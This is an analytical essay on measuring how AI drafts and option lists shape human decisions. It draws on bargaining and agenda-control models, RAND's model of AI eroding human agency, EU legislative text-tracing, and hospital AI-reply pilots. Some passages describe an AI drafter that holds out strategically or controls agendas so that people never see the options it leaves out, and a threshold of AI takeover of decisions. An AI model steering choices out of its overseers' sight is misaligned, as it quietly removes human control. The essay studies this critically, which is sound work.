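The permit official got four options, and a list can help her a great deal. In *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020) studied a proposer who doesn't know what the other side wants and can offer a menu instead of a single option. Under some conditions, for instance when the chooser is less likely to hold a view the closer it is to the proposer's, the proposer's best menu contains every option from the fallback to the proposer's ideal. The permit official's menu would then include every limit from zero to $10,000, and she would pick $5,000, exactly what she wanted, even though the AI-origin share would be 100 percent and the edit distance zero.

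The range of a list matters more than its length. If the fallback is zero and the AI system offers limits of $7,000, $8,000, $9,000 and $10,000, the chooser will pick $7,000, which is worse for her than being offered only $5,000. Kartik and colleagues also found that the proposer offers less choice when it expects the chooser's views to be close to its own, because it has less reason to expect a veto. A short list is therefore not good evidence of a conflict between them.

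The official can also refuse every option and ask for another draft. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, found that this can nearly eliminate the drafter's advantage. If the drafter starts high and keeps compromising, a patient official ends up close to her ideal. But the model also has equilibria in which refusing barely helps. Suppose the drafter knows that the official wants either $4,000 or $7,000 and thinks $7,000 is much more likely. It first proposes slightly less than $4,000. An official who wants $4,000 accepts at once. An official who wants $7,000 refuses, which reveals her preference, and the drafter proposes $10,000 from then on. She accepts, because $10,000 is $3,000 too high and having no rule would be $7,000 too low.

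The log of that exchange would show a rejected draft followed by an accepted one, which looks like a person exercising control, even though the drafter got its ideal outcome. Today's chatbots don't usually bargain like this. If she asks for a lower limit, a chatbot will normally write it in. The result applies better to a drafter that plans ahead and holds out for a position, such as an AI agent negotiating on behalf of another department.

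Whoever sets the order of a group's votes can have power without writing any of the options. Suppose three council members rank three plans as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. If the council votes on two plans first and then puts the winner against the third, the plan held back until last always wins. *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) extended this idea to votes on several issues at once, where a person who controls the agenda can almost always get any outcome they want. If people wrote all three plans and an AI system only scheduled the votes, the AI-origin share and the first-option acceptance rate would both be zero, even though the AI system's schedule determined which plan won.

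This power has limits. It needs several voters, so it doesn't apply to an official who decides alone. *Limits on Agenda Control* (Feld, Grofman and Miller) showed that plausible agendas tend to produce outcomes near the centre of the voters' views. Voters can also defend themselves by thinking ahead instead of voting for their favourite at each step. However, *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* found that the agenda setter regains some influence under the more varied procedures that real legislatures use.

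### RAND's model of lost agency

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, a US policy research organization, try to find a way to measure the slow change that worried Kulveit and colleagues. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. The central concept here is the decisive coalition, a group that can settle a choice if its members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

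They propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones and the composition of the minimal ones. On a committee of five people that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten of them and every one is all human. The model has three routes by which people can lose agency, and this committee can illustrate each:

- Human disenfranchisement means fewer people in decision-making roles. If the committee shrinks to three people, two of them can decide.
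- AI enfranchisement means that AI systems gain decision-making power. If they take two of the five seats, nine of the ten minimal coalitions include at least one AI system.
- AI agenda control means that AI systems shape which alternatives reach the people who decide. All five members are still human, and so are all ten minimal coalitions.

Counting who votes would detect the first two changes but miss agenda control. An analyst could try to fix this by asking who can bring about each possible outcome, including outcomes not on the list. If only the AI system can add options, no group of people can get an unlisted option adopted without it. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the model, Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three routes, because people never learn about the options that AI leaves out.

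Boudreaux describes a threshold at which AI has shaped all the options that people see, after which people would no longer be in charge. The AI-origin share is a poor measure of how close an organization is to that point. A committee that always gets three AI options and one human option, and always picks an AI one, has a share of 100 percent but still sees human ideas. A better measure would be the share of decisions in which AI wrote every option, which provenance records could show. They could also show whether people added options of their own and whether those were ever adopted. Boudreaux also suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks an AI system handles. Time-stamped records could help with all of these.

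Other parts of the model need different evidence. Whether a coalition is decisive depends on what would happen if its members insisted on something else, so researchers need to study the organization's rules. Records of adopted texts understate the power of a body that mostly blocks proposals, as the Council of the European Union often does, and miss the power of a veto that nobody needed to use. In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations assess whether they could restore human decision-making before they reach that state. That depends on whether staff still have the expertise to write options themselves, which a log of AI drafts can't show. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models might affect human decision-making.

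### Is the right to refuse enough?

One view is that a person who can reject a draft, edit it or ask for another keeps control, whoever wrote it. The models support this view, because as the effort of editing falls towards zero, the adopted limit falls towards the official's ideal, even if the fallback is terrible and the drafter disagrees with her. AI drafting can also widen the choice. Park notes that an AI system can propose actions that would otherwise take a lot of searching to find, and the permit official may never have thought of self-certification by herself. In *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers' experiences with AI systems, a healthcare worker said of the relationship that "the human is still the gold standard."

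This view holds only if people can actually use their right to refuse. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) counts approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks and genuinely override the recommendation. A busy official may not be able to do any of this before her next meeting. In *From Tool to Agent*, a worker whose employer expected staff to build on the system's output said, "The AI recommendation becomes the starting point."

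Asking again may also produce similar answers. Park gave a small GPT model and a small Claude model from late 2025 twenty business dilemmas with two options each. In one, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the firm can either keep producing or stop and find the source. With neutral wording, both models always recommended the option that fit their developers' values, such as stopping production. Park then added pressure from shareholders, competitors or a financial crisis. Across the 60 combinations of dilemma and pressure, GPT's majority recommendation changed in 15 and Claude's in one.

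Park concludes that better prompting can't always fix this, and that a system that proposes the options can gain real authority while managers keep the formal right to approve them. That is plausible for recommendations, but Park's test was narrow. An official who wants a higher limit can tell the system to write a memo for one, which it may do without changing its own recommendation. Some of the rigidity is also welcome, since many people would want a system to keep recommending that a food plant stop and check.

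The opposing view is that setting the range of options is already an exercise of authority, whatever the person then does with them. Bachrach and Baratz made a similar point about issues that never come up for decision. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* argues that the space of options is never neutral, because the system's descriptions have already made some futures look realistic or responsible and others risky. Adding options doesn't solve this, since the illusion of choice can arise even when there are many. The paper borrows a distinction from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit between opting, in which a person confronts a momentous choice as her own, and drifting, in which she enters a future through inertia. AI can lead someone to drift while everything she does looks voluntary.

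It also argues that human oversight focuses on the wrong person, because it protects the professional who uses the system and neglects the people affected by the decision. All three indicators have this weakness, since they compare the permit official with the AI system and leave out the homeowner whose contractor will now inspect his own work.

The argument is hard to apply in full to office drafting. It concerns rare, life-changing choices that are hard to undo, such as choosing a career, whereas a permit rule can be repealed next year. It is also too broad, because teachers, families and markets shape what people see as possible too, as the paper acknowledges. Shaping the options therefore can't by itself show that someone has lost control.

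Much of the disagreement depends on whether the person would notice a missing option. An official with twenty years in the permit office can look at four options and ask why borrowing reviewers from the next county isn't among them, so her right to ask again is very valuable. Someone in her first week has the same right but doesn't know what to ask for. The two could produce identical records. To tell them apart, an office would need to know what its decision-makers knew before they read the list.

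### What she would have chosen anyway

Even a perfect record of where adopted options came from can overstate an AI system's power. Who Rules America's *Studying Power* quotes a 1957 definition by Robert Dahl, in which A has power over B to the extent that A "can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". If the permit official would have chosen self-certification without any help, the AI system had no power over her by this definition, no matter how much of its wording she adopted. The same is true of the drafter with an ideal of $5,000. Its proposals make up 100 percent of the adopted options, but the official would have set the same limit herself.

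The reverse can happen too. Suppose the old rule already sets the limit at $7,000. The official would accept anything from $3,000 to $7,000, so a drafter whose target is $10,000 can't improve on the old rule. The limit stays at $7,000 and the AI-origin share is zero. But the result is closer to the drafter's target than when the fallback was $4,000 and the official adopted its proposal of $6,000. Some theorists would call this luck, because they reserve "power" for changing outcomes from what they would otherwise have been. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund 2005) criticizes this distinction. It is still useful for someone who wants to know whether AI is changing an office's decisions, because a drafter that benefits from an old rule hasn't changed anything.

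The counterfactual objection is correct about any single decision, and an origin record alone can't resolve it, but an office can collect evidence about it. Boudreaux told RAND that he lays out his own ideas before asking a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. If the permit official did this and kept her dated notes, self-certification would count as her idea whenever she had written it down first. The AI-origin share would then cover only options she hadn't already thought of. It would still overstate the AI's influence, since she might have thought of some of those options with another hour's work. Keeping the notes might also make her more attached to her first idea.

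An office could also withhold the AI list from a random half of similar decisions and compare the results. If the limits averaged $5,000 without the list and $6,000 with it, the $1,000 difference would be a direct estimate of how much the list changed the outcome.

What the official "would otherwise do" can change as she relies on AI. In her first year with the system, she might have written a rule with a $5,000 limit unaided, so an AI draft with a $6,000 limit moves the outcome by $1,000. After five years without writing an option of her own, she might have nothing ready, and without the draft the city would have no rule. The same draft would then move the limit by $6,000, but the three indicators would be the same in both years.

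## Tracing the origin of legal texts in parliaments

Political scientists have measured something close to the AI-origin share, using laws instead of office memos. In many legislatures, one body drafts a law, others amend it, and public archives keep the successive versions. Researchers can compare the final law with these versions to find where its wording first appeared. The drafters in these studies are all human, so the results don't show what happens when an AI system writes the draft. But the method is well tested, and critics have had time to find its faults.

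### Three rounds of counting

The European Union suits this kind of study because the European Commission, its executive, is the only body that can propose most laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, can both amend a proposal. A law passes only when they agree on the same text, which can take up to three readings. The Parliament's research service counts 85 provisions in the EU treaties that call for this procedure (EPRS, 2021). Today the institutions usually settle their differences in trilogues, which are informal closed meetings between representatives of all three.

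Laloux and Delreux (2021), in *The origins of EU legislation*, traced the words of 219 acts adopted between 2012 and 2018. An earlier draft of the study, by Laloux and Delreux, *Agenda-setting, concession-trading or problem-solving?*, covers 278 acts and describes the procedure. They first remove punctuation and very common words such as "the", and cut the other words down to their stems, so that "amended" and "amendment" count as the same word. Then they count in three steps:

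1. They credit the Commission with every word of the final act that also appears in its proposal, and remove those words from the act.
2. They compare the remaining words with the positions that Parliament and the Council adopted before the trilogues. Words found in only one position go to that institution, and words found in both go into a shared category. They remove all of these too.
3. They credit the trilogues with whatever is left, because it appears in none of the earlier documents.

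Each share is a count divided by the total number of words in the act. Suppose the Commission proposes "Firms must report accidents within thirty days." Parliament wants ten days, the Council wants the rule to apply only to large firms, and the final law reads "Large firms must report accidents within ten days or pay a fine." The law has eight words, not counting "must", "within", "or" and "a". The Commission gets credit for "firms", "report", "accidents" and "days", Parliament for "ten", the Council for "large", and the trilogues for "pay" and "fine". The Commission's share is 50 percent, although the other institutions decided who has to report, how quickly, and what happens if they don't.

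The real averages are more lopsided. Egendal's dissertation on trilogues gives the published figures below. The finer breakdown comes from the earlier draft, whose rounded figures add up to 99 percent.

| Where the words first appeared | Published article (219 acts) | Earlier draft (278 acts) |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal | 63% | 62% |
| Positions of Parliament and the Council | 33% | 24% in both, 6% in Parliament's only, 3% in the Council's only |
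| Trilogues | 4% | 4% |

In the draft, the Commission's share ranged from 53 percent for laws handled by Parliament's employment committee to 81 percent for those handled by its regional development committee. Laloux and Delreux suggest that the regional development figure may be high because the three institutions coordinate closely on regional funding before the Commission publishes anything. If so, some of the text credited to the Commission reflects agreements the other two institutions had already helped to make. In the published article, Laloux and Delreux also found that the proposal contributes less of the final text when the institutions disagree more.

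The matching rule favours the Commission because its proposal comes first and so gets credit for any word it shares with the final act. If the Council writes a new article about inspections, and the proposal already used "inspection" and "authority" somewhere else, those words can count as the Commission's. Reducing words to their stems makes such accidental matches more likely. The 63 percent figure therefore probably somewhat overstates how much of the text the Commission drafted.

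### Many words, little bargaining power

Studies that measure power by comparing what each EU institution wanted with what it got mostly find that the Council is strongest, although the word shares alone might suggest that the Commission dominates lawmaking. Egendal describes one such study by Costello and Thomson (2013), in which a model predicted outcomes with the fewest errors when it gave the Commission no influence.

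Both results can be correct, because the word count covers the whole law, including definitions and routine provisions that nobody disputes, while bargaining studies cover the points in dispute. The Commission may therefore write most of the text even if it loses on most of the disputed points.

The Commission may also write what it expects Parliament and the Council to accept. Hermansson and Cross (2016), in *Tracking Amendments to Legislation and Other Political Texts*, note that a speechwriter's draft may likewise survive because the writer guessed correctly what the politician wanted. The Commission's guesses vary in quality. Laloux and Panning (2021), in *Why Defend Something I Don't Agree with?*, found that conflicts inside the Commission affect how it anticipates the positions of Parliament and the Council.

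Text can also survive because it is hard to change. *The effect of trilogues on the European Commission's success in legislative negotiations* (Laloux, 2024) describes two ways the Commission can defend a proposal. It can threaten to withdraw the proposal if amendments would distort its purpose. It can also formally object to one of Parliament's amendments, which the Council can then accept only by a unanimous vote instead of the usual qualified majority. These are real examples of the editing cost in the permit example. A surviving paragraph adds the same number of words to the Commission's share whether everyone likes it or one government refuses to reopen it.

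The 4 percent for trilogues needs similar care. In their draft, Laloux and Delreux argue that trilogues mostly combine positions that Parliament and the Council have already approved, so worries about secret lawmaking may be overstated. Egendal objects that the method treats all words as equally important, and that the 4 percent could include the most crucial or controversial parts of a law. The objection seems right to me-

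- in a 20,000-word law, 4 percent is about 800 words, which leaves plenty of room for new penalties and exemptions.

### What the Council takes out

In the draft figures, only 3 percent of the words come from the Council's position alone, half of Parliament's 6 percent. This is odd if the Council is the stronger institution. One of two explanations Laloux and Delreux offer is that the Council usually adopts its position after Parliament does, so it has probably copied in amendments it was willing to accept. Those words are counted in the shared 24 percent, even if Parliament proposed them first.

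The other explanation is that the Council exerts influence by blocking text, which leaves no words in the final act to count. Its stricter voting rules tend to keep it closer to the status quo than Parliament, so it is more likely to reject parts of a proposal than to add to it.

Suppose a proposal has 100 sentences, and the Council insists on cutting 40 of them and accepts the rest unchanged. All 60 sentences of the law come from the proposal, so the Commission's share is 100 percent and the Council's is zero, despite its cuts. In the terms used for AI drafts, Laloux and Delreux measure the draft-derived share, which is 100 percent here, while retention is 60 percent. Likewise, if an official struck two of the five measures in an AI draft and signed the rest, the draft-derived share would not reflect those cuts.

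Retention shows that somebody cut the text, but identifying who did requires a record of the amendments. In *Opening the black box of the Spanish legislative Process*, Palau Roqué, Casas Salleras and colleagues (2026) provide one for Spain, covering all 117,575 amendments proposed to government bills from 1996 to 2023 and the parliamentary groups that proposed them. Even with such a record, software that looks for matching text can miss deletions because, as Rodilla Lázaro and Casas point out in *Large Language Models for Text Reuse*, an amendment may name the article to delete without repeating its words. They are developing a method based on language models to handle these cases, using about 93,000 Spanish amendments, more than 5,000 of them coded by hand.

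### Counting additions and deletions together

Gava, Jaquet and Sciarini, in *Legislating or Rubber-Stamping?*, avoid part of this problem by comparing bills before and after they go through the Swiss parliament. They split each text into pairs of neighbouring words and calculate:

Dissimilarity = 1 − shared pairs ÷ (shared pairs + pairs only in the bill + pairs only in the law)

If the two texts share ten pairs and each has one pair of its own, the score is 1 − 10/12, or about 0.17. Deletions count too, so cutting 40 percent of a bill and adding nothing gives a score of about 0.40. The score measures how much parliament as a whole changed the government's text, but not which party or chamber made the change.

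One bill from 2003 concerned investigations by a parliamentary oversight delegation. Under the original text, the delegation had to decide unanimously whether another inquiry needed its permission. The final law required a two-thirds majority instead, and required the delegation to hear the government before deciding on permission. Human coders rated this as a medium change, meaning that parliament changed the bill's means but kept its purpose. Across 100 human-rated bills, word pairs predicted the ratings better than single words or longer word sequences did.

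Only 20 of roughly 1,700 bills scored above 0.8. Parliament had rewritten or cut large parts of most of them. For example, it removed the whole section on asylum and foreigners from one budget bill. But another bill scored 0.83 after minor changes because it was very short. Gava and colleagues also remove numbers before comparing texts. This could hide a change to a deadline or a budget, but most numbers in Swiss bills are article numbers or references to other documents, and scores calculated with the numbers left in correlate at 0.96 with the original scores.

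The Swiss parliament changed bills more when they were subject to direct democracy, ranked high on its agenda or attracted media attention. Members have limited time and seem to spend it on bills that others are watching. A bill may therefore be lightly edited because everybody liked it or because few people read it closely, and the same is true of an AI draft.

### Checking the software against human readers

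Hermansson and Cross tested whether edit distance can stand in for human judgment. Their program, DocuToads, counts word edits but treats moving a passage as a single edit. They ran it on 20 EU laws that had gone to a conciliation committee, the last stage of negotiation. Other researchers had already identified 525 substantive amendments to these laws by hand. Comparing the Council's, Parliament's and final versions of each law gave 60 pairs of texts. DocuToads' edit counts accounted for 84 percent of the variation in the number of amendments the researchers had found, compared with 73 percent for plain Levenshtein distance.

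The Council's and Parliament's versions of a 1998 law on Socrates, an EU education programme, differed by 1,768 edits using Levenshtein distance but only 396 using DocuToads. Much of this gap arose because the list of possible activities had moved from one article to the next.

Hermansson and Cross then read the 100 articles on which DocuToads and the human coders disagreed most. In 31 of them, the coders had counted a small change in wording as a full amendment. A negation or a new budget figure can change a law a great deal in very few edits, as when one "not" reversed the permit decision. But in 15 articles the coders had missed substantive changes that the software found, so hand coding is not a perfect standard either.

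A second test used 66 German bills, for which earlier researchers had counted how many articles parliament changed. Hermansson and Cross's count of articles with more than 25 edits explained 87 percent of the variation in the human counts, though they had picked 25 because it gave the best fit. The total number of edited words explained only 26 percent. A single total can't distinguish a long rewrite of one article from small changes to ten.

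These results may also overstate how well the method works on other texts. Legal drafters follow strict conventions and have few ways to word the same rule, so a change in wording often signals a change in meaning. Hermansson and Cross warn that the method suits texts that people redraft and in which every word matters. Office memos follow looser conventions, so edit distance is probably a weaker guide to changes in their meaning.

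### Laws that nobody disputed

Even an accurate count can mislead if it mixes different kinds of decision. Cross and Hermansson (2017), in *Legislative amendments and informal politics in the European Union*, used edit distance to compare Commission proposals with the resulting laws. They found that the amount of change depends on the characteristics of the proposal and on the formal and informal settings in which the institutions negotiate, with more amendments when they negotiate informally.

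Laloux disputes this last finding. He points out that some proposals pass at first reading because Parliament and the Council have nothing to argue about. These "trivial agreements" made up 19 percent of the laws in his sample, and they barely change the Commission's text. Grouping them with laws negotiated through the formal procedure lowers that group's average amount of change and makes informal negotiation look more disruptive by comparison.

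Counting trivial agreements as formal negotiations can greatly distort comparisons with informal ones. Suppose that formal and informal negotiations both change 40 percent of a proposal's words, while trivial agreements change 5 percent. If half of the "formal" group consists of trivial agreements, its average is 22.5 percent, and informal negotiation appears to produce almost twice as much change. Laloux put trivial agreements in their own category and found that informal negotiations did not lead to more changes than the formal process.

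An office could easily make the same mistake with AI drafts. If it starts using AI for routine licence renewals, its average edit distance will fall even if staff check difficult decisions as carefully as before. Reporting routine and disputed decisions separately would prevent the mistake, as long as someone classifies the decisions before looking at the edits.

### Before the first draft

All of these studies start with a published proposal, but people usually argue about a law for some time before anyone drafts a proposal. Capaul (2024), in *Patterns of Legislative Agenda Setting*, studied this earlier stage in 15 Swiss cases, using about 30 interviews, official documents and committee transcripts. In Switzerland, as in other countries, officials start drafting after they receive a formal mandate, which may contain only a general aim or very precise instructions.

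Capaul found that the administration and parliamentary committees negotiate over which issues get a mandate and which policy alternatives the drafters should consider. Political scientists have sometimes used a rule of thumb that governments initiate 90 percent of laws. Capaul thinks naming a single initiator is too simple, because a ministry may be preparing a report on an issue while members of parliament are already demanding action. He chose his 15 cases for their variety, so they can't show how often committees shape a mandate. They show that the author of the first draft may be carrying out someone else's idea.

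A mandate raises the same problem as a prompt. If a committee asks for a particular exemption, counting words will still attribute it to the government's draft. Capaul traced origins back at most five years before each mandate, because otherwise the search might never end. He also had to work around the confidentiality of the government's internal discussions.

### Why the archives make this possible

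For each EU act, Laloux and Delreux needed the Commission's proposal, Parliament's position, the Council's position and the final law. They got the proposal and the final law from EUR-Lex, the EU's online legal database, and Parliament's position from its website. Most of the Council's positions were in a public register, and they obtained the others through formal requests. They also had to identify which Council text set out its position before the first trilogue, often by searching other Council papers for that text's date or reference number.

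Public archives can contain errors as well. Ovadek's *Legislative Output of the European Union* uses corrected dates for older proposals because they are more reliable than the raw dates in EUR-Lex. A wrong date matters when credit goes to whoever wrote something first. Even a correct date shows only when an institution adopted a document, and somebody may have suggested a passage in it months earlier.

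Hermansson and Cross add that researchers can measure each participant's success only if they know who was responsible for each version. EU institutions meet this condition because they publish their positions under their own names. In an ordinary office, several people and an AI system may work on the same file without anyone recording who wrote which version.

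## How much of an AI draft survives in professional use

Many hospitals keep a record of who wrote each version of a message to a patient. When a patient writes through an online portal, a language model drafts a reply, and the clinician can start from that draft or from an empty box. The hospital's software stores the draft, the clinician's choice and the message sent.

A reply to a patient is usually a smaller decision than a permit rule, and the clinician sees one draft instead of a list of four. But the reply can decide something important, such as whether a person with a swollen leg needs to come in today. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies published between 2023 and 2025. In the live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. Each pilot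 is a single deployment, usually with GPT-4, which is now an old model.

### One pilot, three rates

Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, followed 162 clinicians at Stanford Health Care for five weeks in the summer of 2023. The average clinician sent 79.3 replies, had an AI draft available for 59.4 of them, and clicked "start with draft" 8.6 times. About 11 percent of replies therefore began as an AI draft, although the paper reports a mean use rate of 20 percent.

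| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Each clinician's own use rate, averaged over clinicians | 20% |
| Drafts used ÷ replies with a draft available (8.6 ÷ 59.4) | 14% |
| Drafts used ÷ all replies (8.6 ÷ 79.3) | 11% |

The 20 percent average gives every clinician the same weight. Someone who sent two replies and started one from a draft has a rate of 50 percent, and counts as much as a nurse who sent 250. This made a large difference in the gastroenterology clinics, where physicians and advanced practitioners had an average rate of 24 percent but used only 1.1 drafts each out of 12.9 available, or about 9 percent. The ten gastroenterology nurses used 45 drafts each, together about a third of all the drafts used by the 162 clinicians.

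The 14 percent is the best guide to what clinicians did when they could choose whether to use a draft. The 11 percent also depends on how many messages the system could handle. A quarter of the replies had no draft, mostly because the hospital had excluded messages that were not in English, had an attachment or came from someone writing on the patient's behalf. Of the three figures, the 11 percent is closest to the AI-origin share, because its denominator is all replies. The two still differ, because Garcia and colleagues logged the click that opened a draft but not the edits that followed. A doctor who opened the draft, deleted it and wrote her own reply therefore counts as a user.

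### What happens after the click

NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes a much larger study of more than 55,000 patient messages between October 2023 and August 2024. Clinicians started from the draft in 19.4 percent of the cases where they saw one. Because this is a percentage of drafts shown, the comparable Stanford figure is 14 percent, not 20 percent.

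The NYU researchers also found that clinicians preferred drafts that were shorter, easier to read and more informative. Physicians tended to prefer concise, neutral text, while support staff were more receptive to a warm tone. A clinician may therefore reject a draft because of its style even if she agrees with its medical advice.

The mix of staff can also change the rate of use. Afshar, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers*, studied 27 physicians at the University of Wisconsin's health system, who used 17.5 percent of 7,605 drafts. After engineers rewrote the model's instructions partway through, physicians gave fewer drafts a thumbs-down (8.2 percent instead of 12.0) but didn't use more of them. Afshar and colleagues suggest that the physicians may already have formed an opinion of the tool. When the hospital later added 17 nurses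 and more training, use rose to 35.8 percent. Because the staff had changed, the higher overall rate doesn't show that physicians had come to trust the drafts.

The Wisconsin study is especially useful because it measured edit distance too, using a version of Levenshtein distance that counts swapping two neighbouring characters as one edit. Its published table puts unused drafts and heavily rewritten ones in the same category. They can be separated approximately by assuming that any reply at least two-thirds similar to its draft began from that draft:

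| What happened to the draft | Number of drafts | Share of used drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Sent unchanged | 18 | 1% |
| Sent nearly unchanged (at least 97.5% similar) | 184 | 14% |
| Edited, but still at least two-thirds similar | 502 | 38% |
| Used, but less than two-thirds similar | 623 | 47% |
| Not used | 6,278 | |

Physicians sent fewer than 3 percent of all drafts unchanged or nearly unchanged, which was 15 percent of the drafts they used. Both figures are low enough to suggest that physicians were reading what they sent. But a "nearly unchanged" 500-character reply can include 12 characters of edits, which is enough to add the word "not" and reverse the meaning of a sentence.

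A Dutch hospital reported much higher use. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, analyzed 919 replies by 100 physicians at the University Medical Center Groningen. The physicians started from the draft in 529 cases, or 58 percent. The paper reports that 43 percent "used a large part of the suggested text", but that is 43 percent of the 529 replies that began from a draft, which comes to 227 replies, or about 25 percent of all 919. "A large part" is also a generous description, since the threshold was a word match of only 10 percent.

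In the other 302 cases, physicians clicked on the draft but kept almost none of it by this measure. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues set the threshold because they thought some physicians might have opened the draft by mistake. Orthopedics started all 27 of its replies from the draft, but only 41 percent of them passed the threshold, so clicking there looks more like a habit than a judgment about each draft.

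For the 227 replies above the threshold, the median ROUGE-1 score, which measures shared words, was 0.86. Replies that physicians started from an empty box scored 0.16. Physicians who kept text therefore tended to keep a lot of it, but the 0.86 doesn't cover the other 692 replies. It is also high partly because Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues had already removed the replies with the least matching text.

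Some of the Groningen scores are hard to reconcile. For the 302 replies below the threshold, the median ROUGE-1 score was 0.58, while the median BLEU-1 score, which also counts shared single words, was 0.01. Drafts in this group were typically 50 words long and replies 37, so differences in length can't explain a gap this large. If the higher score is right, many of these physicians kept much more than 10 percent. The paper also gives a percentage of "words adjusted", but calculates it from the change in length, so a physician who replaced all 50 words of a draft with 50 different words would score zero.

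Drafts have probably become easier to accept since these pilots. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing which system wrote each one. On a four-point scale of expected editing effort, drafts from Epic, which supplies the record software at most of these hospitals, averaged 2.38. Drafts from the hospital's own systems, built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 1.46 and 1.41. These are ratings, not logs of real edits. Both models are also from 2025, so hospitals that use current models may see different rates from the ones above.

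### Bids and climate reports

Averages are even less informative for longer documents, because people may keep one part and throw out another. Yu and colleagues also give results for each of 44 answers in the public contract bid, in which only 7.9 percent of the AI system's text survived. The median answer kept 1.2 percent of its draft. Nine answers kept between 20 and 50 percent, and none kept more than half. Most of the surviving text was technical description. Yu and colleagues conclude that the draft served as scaffolding rather than finished copy.

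An editor can replace a draft because she disagrees with it or because she has information the system lacks. Yu and colleagues have some evidence on this from a different bid, which the company's staff had written before the system existed. They had the system draft its own answers and used a language model to compare the two versions. The comparison found 70 specific gaps in the system's answers. In 48 of them, the missing information, such as subcontractors' registration numbers, was nowhere in the material the system had received. In only 15 did the system have the information and fail to use it. The exact split is uncertain because a language model judged the answers and the system's developers ran the test. But missing information is a plausible reason for low retention, and it has little to do with people resisting the AI's proposals.

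Text that survives from an AI draft can still contain a person's decision. One phrase shared by the draft and the submitted bid quotes a licence price of 24 Australian dollars per seat per month. A person at the company probably chose that price, because the AI system works from a file of notes for each bid, which sets out the company's positioning and can include its prices. A text comparison still attributes the phrase to the AI system.

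In the climate assessment, the result depends heavily on which draft the researchers compare with the final text. The 13 scientists kept nearly all of the AI draft's themes. Buck and colleagues describe the 168 sentences in the final report with no counterpart in that draft as new human work, but the process had started before the draft, and AI also wrote text after it.

The assistant first proposed an 82-sentence outline. The scientists kept the themes of 81 of those sentences and expanded the outline to 121 sentences, of which 45 were new. The assistant then turned the edited outline into the draft that Buck and colleagues used for the comparison. Some themes credited to the AI draft may therefore have come from the scientists' edits to the outline.

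After the draft, the scientists often told the assistant what to change instead of typing the changes themselves. AI generated about 80 percent of all revisions, so some of the 168 "human" sentences may be in the assistant's words. Gemini, the model behind the assistant, estimated that AI contributed 25 percent of the content of the revisions. Buck and colleagues treat this estimate as exploratory because they can't easily check it. A provenance record would need to credit the scientist for the instruction and the assistant for the wording.

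Matching by theme also hides changes of direction. The draft recommended refining the use of statistical early warning signals for a collapse of the Atlantic currents. The final report recommended moving beyond purely statistical signals and developing physics-based indicators. Buck and colleagues use this pair as an example of a sentence that the scientists kept and elaborated, but one could equally call it a replacement. Elsewhere, the scientists contradicted the draft's claim of a full scientific consensus that the currents were weakening, and added evidence the draft had missed that the currents might be more stable than people thought.

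These edits are good evidence that the experts did more than approve the draft. It's harder to know whether the draft narrowed what they considered. Buck and colleagues asked the experts whether it had anchored their thinking, and four agreed, three disagreed and six were neutral. The study had no comparison group that wrote a report without AI, so the experts' opinions are the only evidence on this point.

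### Whose medical decision?

To find out whether a decision changed, somebody has to read the edits. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, did this for 200 notes that AI systems had drafted by listening to patient visits. They found 713 edits and sorted them by subject. An edit could count under several headings:

- 40 percent concerned orders for tests and procedures
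- 30 percent concerned symptoms
- 27 percent concerned medication
- 26 percent concerned a diagnosis
- 7 percent concerned tone or how certain the note sounded.

In one example, a clinician changed the dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" to "500 mg". The sample contained only notes that clinicians had edited, so it can't show how often they left a draft unchanged.

The doctor usually decides on a treatment during the visit, before the AI system writes it down, so when she corrects one of these visit notes, she is restoring a decision she has already made. With a patient message, she may read the AI system's answer before she has formed her own.

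One way to see what difference this makes is to compare drafts with replies by clinicians who never saw them. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) did this at Dartmouth in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* They trained models on most of a set of 146,000 conversations from a hospital's patient portal. Their main results, however, come from 100 partly synthetic patient messages, which paid clinicians answered for the study with guidance on what a good reply contains. A separate test used 300 replies that clinicians had actually sent.

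For each sentence of the clinician's reply, a judge model looked for matching content in the AI draft. Content found only in the reply counted as something the clinician would have to add, and content found only in the draft as something she would have to delete. The best-scoring model was Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt that described common themes. About 20 percent of its draft matched the reply (predicted retention), and 43 percent of the reply was already in the draft (the predicted draft-derived share). The combined score was 26 percent, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as a 26 percent reduction in editing. This interpretation assumes that adding a sentence takes as much effort as deleting one, although deleting is usually much easier.

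In the study's most useful comparison, Seegmiller and colleagues used one clinician's reply as the draft for another's, and the score was 24 percent. A colleague's reply would therefore need about as much editing as the best AI draft. If an office's staff rewrite three-quarters of the text an AI system gives them, the office can't conclude that they are rejecting the AI's judgment until it knows how much of each other's text they would rewrite.

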